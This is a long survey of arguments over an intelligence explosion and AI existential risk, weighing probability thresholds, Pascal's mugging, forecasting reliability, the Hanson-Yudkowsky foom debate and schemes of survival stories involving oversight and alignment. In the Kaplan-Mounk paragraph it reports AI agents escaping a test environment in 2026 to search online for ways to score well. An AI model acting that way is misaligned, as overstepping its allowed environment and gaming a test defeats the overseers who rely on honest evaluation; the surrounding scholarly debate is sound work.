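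*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, because money and computing power also drive it. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. In the simple growth model with β at 1 and λ at 1.05, for example, if the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would be only about five days shorter. Current measurements of AI progress are far too rough to detect a difference that small.

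## Acting on a possibility whose probability is disputed

No one can tell from current measurements whether an intelligence explosion is coming, but companies and governments have to decide now what to build, fund and restrict. Several writers argue that at least some of these decisions do not require agreement on how likely an explosion is.

### Bostrom's exchange in Futures

In 2003 the journal Futures published Bostrom's article "When Machines Outsmart Humans", and five commentators responded. Bostrom, in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, answered them by separating the three claims he had defended:

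1. There is a substantial probability that machines will outsmart humans within 50 years.
2. This would have immense consequences for many things people care about.
3. People should therefore give the scenario serious attention.

Ellen Jenkins agreed that the scenario deserved serious attention but denied that it had a substantial probability. She thought Bostrom had mistaken progress towards the modest goals of everyday AI research for progress towards autonomous, superintelligent beings. Bostrom replied that he had never assumed in his argument that researchers were aiming at such beings. He added that her only evidence against a substantial probability was that many AI researchers doubted that fully autonomous and conscious AI was possible, but that many others believed it was.

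Jenkins's position is consistent. Bostrom infers the need for attention from the probability and the consequences together, but she can reject his view of the probability and still accept his conclusion for another reason. She may have thought, for example, that a small probability is enough when the consequences are large. She and Bostrom could then support the same research while disagreeing about the forecast.

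Steve Fuller took nearly the opposite view. He accepted the substantial probability but seemed to doubt that the consequences would be immense or that the subject needed serious attention. In his view, knowledge changes history when it reaches a critical mass of reasonably well-off people, and Bostrom had not shown that ordinary people would have superhuman computers. Bostrom answered that AI programs are cheap to copy, and that even a few could change the world through their inventions.

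Rakesh Kapoor disputed none of the three claims, but he considered developing such machines undesirable. People can therefore agree that the subject deserves attention and still disagree about whether to build the machines. Bostrom thought it "very far from obvious" that trying to slow their development would make them less dangerous. Another commentator, Jerry Ravetz, welcomed the article as a warning that would help people draw up "the lines of struggle". Bostrom asked for open minds instead, because people understood so little about the consequences.

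### How likely is likely enough

In 2012 Chalmers made a smaller demand, writing that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would make it a good idea for at least a hundred people to think hard about it now. This might not improve the outcome, but he pointed out that nobody can judge whether it would without first doing a good deal of thinking.

A hundred people are about one in 80 million of the world's population. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $20 million. If a singularity has a 1% probability, the expense is worthwhile as long as a year of their work would be worth at least $2 billion in that event, since 1% of $2 billion is $20 million. Two billion dollars is roughly 0.002% of what the world produces in a year.

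The same reasoning applies to any precaution. Suppose it costs C whether or not the event happens, and brings a benefit B if the event does happen. If p is the probability of the event, the precaution is worth taking when

p × B > C, or equivalently p > C / B

Now suppose that a long worldwide halt to AI development would cost $1 trillion, and would be worth $5 trillion if an explosion were otherwise coming. The halt is worthwhile only if p is above 20%. Someone who puts p at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% should both pay for the hundred researchers, but only the second should support the halt. Their disagreement about p matters only for measures whose thresholds lie between 2% and 50%, though they may also disagree about the costs and benefits.

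Chalmers's remark therefore supports research into the singularity but gives little reason for or against expensive measures. *Radical Optionality* also recommends relatively cheap measures. It starts from a "real possibility" that within ten years AI will change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because everything else about such AI is so uncertain, it recommends that governments build the capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios. "Real possibility" is too vague to compare with a probability threshold. This matters little while preparation is cheap, but a government that wanted to justify an expensive measure this way would need to say how probable it thought the change was.

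### Hansson's tests for mere possibility arguments

When nobody can estimate a probability at all, people often argue from what could happen. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) calls this a mere possibility argument and examines its use in debates about nanotechnology. The negative form opposes an action because it can lead to something that should not happen, and the positive form recommends an action because it can lead to something good.

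Hansson accepts some such arguments. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to tell him that it could be loaded, even though there is no reason to believe it is. But people can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could cause a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing.

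Hansson proposes two tests for an argument that A might lead to B. In the *test of alternative effects*, we ask whether A could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. In the *test of alternative causes*, we ask whether B, or something equally important, is just as plausible without A. For example, critics say that nanotechnology could widen the gap between people with access to it and people without. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could do this, so it is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

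Both tests can be applied to the proposals to halt AI development and to hasten it.

| | Halt AI | Hasten AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mere possibility argument | AI can lead to an explosion that wipes out humanity | AI can lead to an explosion that ends disease |
| Alternative effect | The same machines can prevent some other disaster that would have wiped out humanity | The same machines can escape human control and kill people |
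| Alternative cause | After a halt, a less careful group can build the machines in secret | Ordinary medical research can end the same diseases |

If nobody has evidence that any of these possibilities is more plausible than its rival, the arguments for halting AI and for hastening it both fail. As Hansson notes, an equally important rival possibility only cancels the original argument. The failure of the argument for halting AI is therefore not a reason to hasten it. The pistol case is different because the visitor gains nothing important by pulling the trigger.

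A supporter of a halt might object that extinction is permanent, whereas a halt would only delay cures. This is a good reply to someone who wants to speed up AI to get cures sooner, although people who die during the delay would never receive them. The objection does not address the alternative effect in the table, where extinction is possible with or without a halt.

The next step is to look for specific evidence. In one of Hansson's examples, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him answers that the newspapers say the same about eggs and milk. His friend replies that about half of smokers die early because of smoking. The friend has replaced a possibility with a probability, so the comparison with eggs no longer works.

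There is some evidence of this kind about AI, though it is much weaker. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with the entrepreneur, Mounk describes how AI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in 2026 and searched the internet for ways to do well on the test. This is evidence that AI can get past limits its developers set, which counts against hastening its development. On the other side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that rivals can match the leading systems within months. If so, a halt by one company or country might achieve little. Neither observation gives a probability of an intelligence explosion, but both make some of the possibilities in the table more plausible.

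### Pascal's mugging

Some people think that concern about an intelligence explosion depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake. Yudkowsky described the problem with such reasoning in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 10³⁰ people unless you give him five dollars. If you think there is only one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths if you refuse is 10¹⁰, so by this calculation you should pay. If you lower the probability, he can name a larger number, so anyone who reasons this way can be exploited by someone who makes an extreme enough threat.

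The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything one gives up by believing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, see similar reasoning among people who count human extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live. They point out that, on this view, preventing extinction should always be everyone's top priority.

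The Pascal's mugging objection does not apply once the probability is no longer tiny. At 1%, a benefit of only $2 billion was enough to justify a hundred researchers. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that have much less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the expected loss from a 1% risk to billions of lives would be large enough to justify drastic measures, but they object that no reliable method supports the 1% estimate.

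People dispute whether the probability is tiny. Kaplan tells Mounk that he cannot categorically rule out that AI will wipe out humanity, but he compares this to the possibility that aliens will land tomorrow. If he is right, an argument based on the size of the stakes may well be a case of Pascal's mugging. But he cannot use the comparison with a mugger to show that the probability is low, because the comparison is fair only if the probability is low.

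A precaution may also have only a tiny chance of making a difference even when the event it guards against is not so improbable. Suppose extinction is 10% likely and a research project lowers that probability by one in a billion, to 9.9999999%. With eight billion people alive, the project saves eight lives on average, which makes it a good investment at an ordinary price. The reasoning starts to resemble Pascal's mugging only if the project is so expensive that its supporters have to count trillions of future people to justify it.

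### Whether the topic distracts from present harms

Floridi objected in 2015 that belief in the singularity is "irresponsibly distracting". He called it a rich-world preoccupation that makes people forget environmental disasters, terrorism, famine and poverty. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone 2022) quotes him complaining five years later that people who consider AI the greatest threat to humanity talk as if war and pollution were science fiction. Among the commentators on Chalmers's paper, McDermott thought that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important subject, and Dennett thought the same of our dependence on the internet.

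Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He said that thousands of people were already thinking about the internet and millions about the environment, and that a hundred could think about the singularity at the same time.

His answer is convincing for a hundred people, but less so for something scarcer, such as a parliament's time. Simeone suggests why a parliament might spend more time on the singularity than it should. She borrows the idea of "slow violence" from the writer Rob Nixon, who uses it for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as the effects of pollution on poor communities. Stories about sudden and spectacular harm, like a machine seizing power in a single strike, attract attention more easily.

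Critics would need evidence about budgets, laws or research to show that the singularity has displaced other subjects. They would also need to show that it has received too much attention, and how much is too much depends on its probability. A thousand researchers may be too few if an intelligence explosion has a 10% chance of happening within a few decades, but a hundred may be too many if the chance is one in a billion.

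Simeone writes that for Bostrom, a logical possibility is enough to justify planning for superintelligence. This does not fit the exchange in Futures, where he began with a substantial probability. It also does not fit a sentence she quotes from his 2014 book, in which he says that refusing to give probabilities would only hide the problem of uncertainty "from view".

### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

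Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not rely on such probabilities at all. Their 2024 essay is about human extinction caused by AI, which is a different event from an intelligence explosion, but they name the development of superintelligent AI as one of its central uncertainties. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- By induction from similar events, as insurers use records of past car accidents. There are no earlier cases of extinction by AI, and they think that comparisons with the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of animals tell us nothing about the chance of superintelligence.
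- By deduction from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
- By personal judgement, supported by a good record of earlier predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament to show how much personal judgements differ. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

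Forecasters' track records cannot settle who is right, because they are a poor test of whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score and about a trillion using the Brier score, both standard measures of accuracy.

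They also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, those who want to restrict AI have to justify their probabilities with more than guesswork.

Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities are useful even for unique events. Someone who gives a number can be held to account, and over time people can see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to publish such forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that they can be useful. But a good record of predicting test scores would not show that someone can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

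One reader of the 2024 essay made a stronger objection, that uncertainty about the risk weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what increases it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

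Forecasters can also err in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. But Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that superforecasters in 2022 gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. This underestimate, like the experts' underestimate of programming scores, is little evidence about extinction, but it shows that forecasters do not always exaggerate what AI can do.

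### Policies that do not need a number

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight Institute, 2025), proposes an alternative to weighing costs and benefits by their probabilities. It recommends robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. People who disagree completely about superintelligence can support all of these.

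However, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligence harder to control. One is to encourage companies to release models that anyone can download. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice depends on a probability, even though they do not state one. Suppose that open releases are worth 4 points if there is no superintelligence, and do 20 points of harm if there is. If p is the probability of superintelligence, the benefits and harms balance when

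4 × (1 − p) = 20 × p

which gives p = 1/6. With these values, anyone who favours open releases must think that superintelligence is less than about 17% likely. The ability to change course would raise the limit, but a model that thousands of people have downloaded is hard to withdraw.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it prefers to ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology has, and answers yes. Both answers can be correct. The possibility of such a change is a reason to prepare, but it is not enough to determine how much a government should spend or which freedoms it should restrict.

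### Decisions in 2026

The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives a range of scenarios for AI up to 2030. A government can use these scenarios to find policies that work in all of them. But if a policy is very valuable in one scenario and harmful in the others, the government also has to judge how likely each scenario is.

Others called for action before the uncertainty was resolved, including in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* explains that pacing the frontier means deliberately slowing or pausing AI progress so that self-improvement does not cause an explosion. Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed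 to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators are a small burden compared with a slowdown, so they are worth having even if the probability of an explosion is low. A coordinated slowdown is a larger burden and may achieve little if some companies refuse to join.

In November some members of the US Congress went further. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. If that estimate is right, even a very expensive pause could be worthwhile, provided it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how Hinton arrived at the figure, since they hold that a probability estimate needs to be justified no matter who gives it.

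Narayanan and Kapoor had given a standard for such measures in May. They consider a government intervention extraordinary if it restricts an activity before it has caused harm, places the burden on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. This is similar to requiring a higher probability for a more burdensome measure, although they count the loss of freedom as a burden and give no figures. The Knight Institute essay recommends investing in resilience instead, such as better cyber defences for hospitals and power grids and stricter screening of synthetic biology orders. These defences are mainly aimed at criminals and hostile states that misuse AI, and might not stop a superintelligence.

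Four months later, in a comment on Anthropic's figures for its own research, Narayanan wrote that neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence was close. He still thought fully automated self-improvement could break the balance that keeps people in control, and he called it a more important and practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Like Jenkins in 2003, he took the scenario seriously without accepting the forecast. He also quoted OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. Regulators could write such a rule before they agree on how likely an explosion is, because it would apply only to a company that tried to remove people from the process. They would still have to decide how much human involvement is enough, since a person who approves every change without understanding it provides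 little control.

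## Proposals for organising the debate

Bostrom's list of three claims made it easy to see which ones each commentator in Futures rejected. Other writers have tried to organise the wider debate about machine intelligence so that people can tell what they disagree about.

### Naming the rejected premise

Chalmers wrote his 2010 argument partly to make anyone who denied that there would be a singularity say which premise was wrong. He later called this aim "partially successful", because only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics had engaged with his arguments in detail. The three mild sceptics had all engaged with them at least a little.

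Setting out an argument as numbered premises can show that two apparently conflicting views are compatible. Aleksander inferred from the state of AI in 2012 that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on its arrival within years, and perhaps within decades, but gave little reason to doubt a premise that allows centuries. Aleksander could be right about the next thirty years even if all the premises are true.

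The demand to name a premise is harder to meet for people who have moderate doubts about all of them. Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 0.7, and each of the other two 0.7 assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all three are true is then only about 0.34, so she should expect the argument to fail, although she cannot say which premise is false. Nielsen's method suits her better, because it lets her give a probability for each step.

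Each premise also claims both that something can be done and that it will be done within a certain time. A critic who rejects the second premise may think that nobody can ever build AI+, or that building it will take two hundred years instead of a few decades. These are very different objections, so the critic has to say which one they mean.

### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. The potential profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success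 might tempt an investor. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that such a chance existed.

Hanson's question separates the size of the possible gain from the evidence that anyone will achieve it. As a real case, he chose the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without becoming dominant in any area. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones, and asked why a small group of AI systems should do any better.

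Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought one factor that mattered was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped people think but did not make the next set of tools by themselves. Hanson was not sure he understood this factor and did not see why AI systems would gain more from early success than teams of people with tools.

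Engelbart's team is a single case, so it cannot show how often such plans fail. Hanson also counted the episodes of mutual improvement that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, and found at most three in all of human history. This suggests a low starting probability that any particular candidate will have such an effect. How much to raise that probability for an AI system depends on whether Yudkowsky is right that its improvement loop would be different in kind. Neither the history of Engelbart's team nor Hanson's count can settle that question.

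Within a few comments, Hanson and Yudkowsky cleared up another apparent disagreement, this one about power, which arose because they used "unfriendly" in different senses. Hanson had listed factors that might let one competitor dominate the others, and he called an innovation "unfriendly" if it had this result. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for a system's values and behaviour, so a mind could be more powerful than all its rivals and still be friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson reworded his post, and Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list and suggested more.

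The rest of the exchange was less orderly. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists among its subjects the likelihood of a sudden takeoff, the need for a theory of friendliness, the future of brain emulation, and recursive self-improvement in general. One of Hanson's closing posts is titled "What Core Argument?", which suggests that the core argument was still unclear to him after weeks of discussion. The two debated again in person in 2011. The collected edition also includes a summary of more than fifty pages by Kaj Sotala.

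### Stating the returns on intelligence

Yudkowsky later wrote a technical report, which he described as a more compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the debate. He agreed with the researcher Anders Sandberg that several people had written formulas for sudden accelerations in economic or technological growth. But he thought that hardly anyone had treated Good's own thesis formally, according to *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), an announcement by MIRI, which published the report.

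In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on cognitive investment. The curve shows how much ability a given investment in thinking produces, and therefore whether a system that reinvests its gains will speed up or slow down. He also proposed that each side state which curves it believes history has already ruled out.

Suppose, for example, that one side holds that doubling the total research effort in a field at least doubles the ability of its machines, and the other that it achieves less. If effort in some field has grown eightfold and ability only fourfold, three doublings of effort have brought two doublings of ability, which is evidence against the first view. Its supporters may reply that this field is a poor guide to AI, because its researchers did not become more intelligent as their machines improved. That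 reply is reasonable, but it is more convincing if they said which fields would be good guides before seeing the figures.

The report also discusses evidence that is harder to interpret, such as the growth of our ancestors' brains. Yudkowsky interprets this growth as a sign that extra brain tissue was bringing ever greater advantages in survival and reproduction, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. Someone else might take it as a direct measure of how much intelligence a larger brain provides. Writing down a curve cannot settle which interpretation is correct, but it does make clear that the disagreement is about what brain size measures.

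Returns also might not follow the same curve everywhere. They might be high while machines are catching up with people and low once the machines are far ahead, and they might be higher in mathematics than in politics. In that case, even with a perfect record of past returns, people could still disagree about returns at the levels of ability that matter most to an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky himself links the 2013 report to the 2008 debate, but his influence on later growth models is less clear. Eth and Davidson, for example, closely follow the form of his proposal when they ask whether returns are high enough to sustain a feedback loop, in their case with a fixed amount of hardware. But models of this kind take their equations from the economics of innovation, so the similarity may come from a common source rather than his influence.

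### Eden's volume and report

Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a think tank in London, recalls in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) that by 2009 his enquiry had made little progress because it was unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. Accounts of the singularity differed about its causes and date, about whether it was an event or a period, and about whether the superintelligent beings would be machines or enhanced people.

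After organising two conference tracks, Eden and three colleagues invited supporters and critics in 2010 to write for a collection provisionally titled *The Singularity Hypothesis*. They wanted the essays to turn the idea of a singularity into a conjecture that evidence could refute. They also asked known critics for short replies, such as Hanson's to Muehlhauser and Salamon, and printed these after the essays. This arrangement makes it harder for critics to attack arguments that nobody has made. Eden complains that critics often attack the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, in which a hostile machine sends robots to hunt people, although most serious writers on the singularity reject that scenario.

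The collection appeared as *Singularity Hypotheses*. Its introduction describes the technological singularity as an event or phase that will radically change civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. Besides AI, it mentions robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as possible causes. Evidence for a singularity in this sense may therefore not be evidence for an intelligence explosion.

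In his 2016 report, Eden narrows the term by arguing that all careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. He also separates scenarios in which machines become superintelligent from those in which people do. Listing the features allows a critic to reject one and accept the others. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts superintelligence and acceleration but doubts that the next step will matter more than earlier ones in the history of the universe.

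Discontinuity is the weak point. Eden allows the turning point to last anything from a few hours to several decades, and he compares it to the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nobody can see. A hypothesis this flexible could fit almost any observed pace of change. To make it testable, its supporters would have to specify which quantity will jump, by how much and over what period.

The report's main purpose was to defend the legitimacy of the debate against people who dismissed it as the "Rapture of the Nerds" or as fear-mongering. Rebutting such dismissals shows that the question deserves an answer, but does not settle it. People can agree that the debate is legitimate whether they give an intelligence explosion a one in a million chance or an even chance. The report also moves between kinds of question. Its discussion of whether people can control AI includes an argument against banning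 research, because a ban would probably drive the work underground.

### Whether "intelligence" keeps one meaning

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reconstruct and examine an argument that begins roughly where Good's ends.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
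3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, like ours but greater. In the second, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal.

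Giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises causes other difficulties. If both premises concern general intelligence, Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligent machine could not think about its goals and revise them, as people do. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the machine may be too narrow to be dangerous. The best Go programs already play far better than people, but they take only the board into account.

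Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, greatly improved Go program. The program would be dangerous only if it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but it would apparently keep its original goal only if it could not realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first thought but not the second.

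This challenges the argument but does not refute it. A machine could have the second thought without acting on it, just as a person can understand that a habit is wrong and continue it. Müller and Cannon reply that this possibility needs its own defence, and that the argument would then no longer depend on the orthogonality thesis. They also say that they could be wrong, and that such a large potential loss is worth investigating even if its probability is very small. They conclude that one argument for existential risk fails, which does not show that the risk is low.

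This objection does not apply to Good's argument, which requires only that a machine can design machines, whether or not it can also reflect on its goals. But anyone who uses the argument to reach a conclusion about human extinction has to add premises like these.

The reconstruction also does not separate possibility from probability. The paper calls superintelligence a "realistic prospect", while *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post announcing the paper, says only that superintelligence is possible. The second premise is about what can go together, not how often a machine will have dangerous goals. Suppose two people both give uncontrollable superintelligence a probability of 30%, but one thinks such a machine would have dangerous goals in 1% of cases and the other in 50%. They can accept the same two premises, yet their probabilities for an uncontrollable superintelligence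 with dangerous goals are 0.3% and 15%.

Müller and Cannon cite Chalmers's paper and Eden's volume as summaries of the discussion, so they knew the earlier attempts to organise it. They do not say that they took their method from either, and checking whether a word keeps its meaning is a standard way to test any argument.

### Sorting the ways in which humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask how humanity could avoid an AI disaster, whereas most writers on AI risk describe how one could happen and leave their critics to object. They start with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their survival stories, one premise is false. The last column of the table compares the stories with Chalmers's categories, a comparison that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not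 make.

| Survival story | What happens | Premise that fails | Nearest category in Chalmers's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | First | Structural obstacle |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | First | Motivational defeater |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Second | None, because AI++ may already exist |
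| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Second | None, for the same reason |

The table shows that the two schemes are very similar, since in both an opponent is expected to say where an argument fails. Cappelen and his co-authors cite Chalmers for a doubt about whether intelligence is a single quantity, but for the structure of their scheme they point to more recent work by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith, who also divided the argument for AI risk into premises.

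An intelligence explosion plays only a small part in the scheme. It is one reason to doubt a technical plateau, but AI might also become dangerously powerful through ordinary progress. A plateau could occur because scientific barriers make such systems physically impossible, or only because they make them too difficult to build in the few thousand years under discussion. Someone who gives a technical plateau a probability of 10% has therefore not said how much of that 10% is the probability that such systems are impossible.

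To estimate the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance of success, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. They think that the obstacles to each story make the most optimistic figures unreasonable, and that the risk is at least about 5%.

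Dung objected that the list of survival stories may be incomplete, so the method gives only an upper bound. In one of his examples, many superintelligent systems exist and the safe ones restrain the dangerous ones. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story and agree that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels. A friend who stays away probably does so for one of the listed reasons.

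The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know why people miss parties from having seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. If the fifth story also had a 50% chance of success after the others failed, the estimate would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%, below the 5% they regard as a reasonable minimum. They might answer that oversight, broadly understood, already includes some of what the fifth story describes, which would make 50% too high for what is left.

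The order of the questions affects who has to produce evidence. Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that writers on the subject usually assume humanity will survive and then ask how likely a catastrophe is, whereas this scheme starts from destruction and looks for ways to avoid it. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence puts the burden on the other side. Neither starting point is evidence about machines, so a careful person should arrive at the same probability from both. If she does not, at least one of her estimates is wrong. Cappelen and his co-authors present their scheme as a useful way to divide up the future, which later work may refine, rather than as the correct classification.

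The scheme is most useful for connecting beliefs with decisions. People who expect a technical plateau can concentrate on lesser harms from AI. Those who put their hope in a ban should prepare to use an accident to win support for one, and those who rely on oversight should invest in tools that detect dangerous systems. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may favour quite different policies because they expect humanity to survive for different reasons.

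### When questions of fact turn into questions of policy

Without such a scheme, the two sides of a debate can talk past each other. In a public debate in 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. A critic who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark later listed several ways in which this had happened.

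All four speakers and the moderator repeatedly moved from whether the threat existed to which policies would be good or bad. The critic pointed out that someone can consider alcoholism a serious problem without wanting to bring back Prohibition. He thought the risk from AI was very large but mildly opposed a recent proposal to ban large training runs. A listener who treats "this is dangerous" as a demand for a ban may reject the factual claim only because they dislike the ban.

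The speakers also argued about dates, although the motion did not mention any. If astronomers found a giant meteor that would hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would deny that it was an existential threat. Dates matter when people decide how soon to act, but "not within twenty years" does not rebut a motion that sets no deadline.

LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Suppose that a disaster is 20% likely if nobody works to prevent it, and 1% likely if enough people do. LeCun could be thinking of the 1% and his opponents of the 20%, and both could be right. They would still have to discuss whether enough people will do the work and whether it will succeed.

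This account comes from a critic who took a side in the debate. But he blamed all the participants, including those he agreed with, and several of the confusions he describes would be easy to prevent. A moderator could ask each speaker to give a probability, a deadline and the precautions they assume before anyone discusses laws.

### For and against strict separation

Participants could go further and divide the whole debate into stages, first settling whether an intelligence explosion is possible, then how likely it is, and only then what to do. A strict version of this plan has two serious faults.

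The first fault is that the same evidence can bear on both possibility and probability. Suppose someone gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that it is easy for machines to design much better machines. A laboratory then demonstrates a machine that has designed a slightly better one without help. This proves that such a step is possible. If the demonstration was also five times as likely with the hypothesis true as with it false, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9, and the probability rises to about 36%. A rule that confined the demonstration to the stage about possibility would discard most of the information it provides.

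The same happens with inconclusive evidence. The critic of the 2023 debate imagined astronomers seeing a fleet of alien spaceships approach Earth. Nobody would have a tested model of what the aliens would do, but it would clearly be wrong to call the danger negligible. The sighting would show that aliens exist and can travel here, and it would make an attack much more likely than it was the day before.

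The second fault is that a separate stage for possibility lets both sides stop before they discuss probability. A supporter can establish that an explosion is possible and go straight to asking for a treaty, while a critic can grant that it is "merely" possible and end the discussion there. The debate may also never get past the first stage, since perhaps nobody will have a conclusive argument that AI++ is possible until somebody builds it. Governments cannot put off every decision until then.

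Defenders of separation can reply that only the questions need to be taken in order, and that the same evidence can count towards every question it is relevant to.

| Evidence | Whether an explosion can happen | How likely it is |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that physics permits AI++, with no hint of how to build it | Removes one way in which it could be impossible | Raises the probability, but only by removing that obstacle |
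| The separate evolution of memory and tool use in octopuses | Adds little, since human beings already show that intelligence can evolve | Raises the probability that human-level intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to produce |
| A machine that designs a slightly better one without help | Proves that one step is possible | Raises the probability, by more if the result was surprising |
| A lasting worldwide ban that governments enforce | Changes nothing about what physics permits | Lowers the probability |

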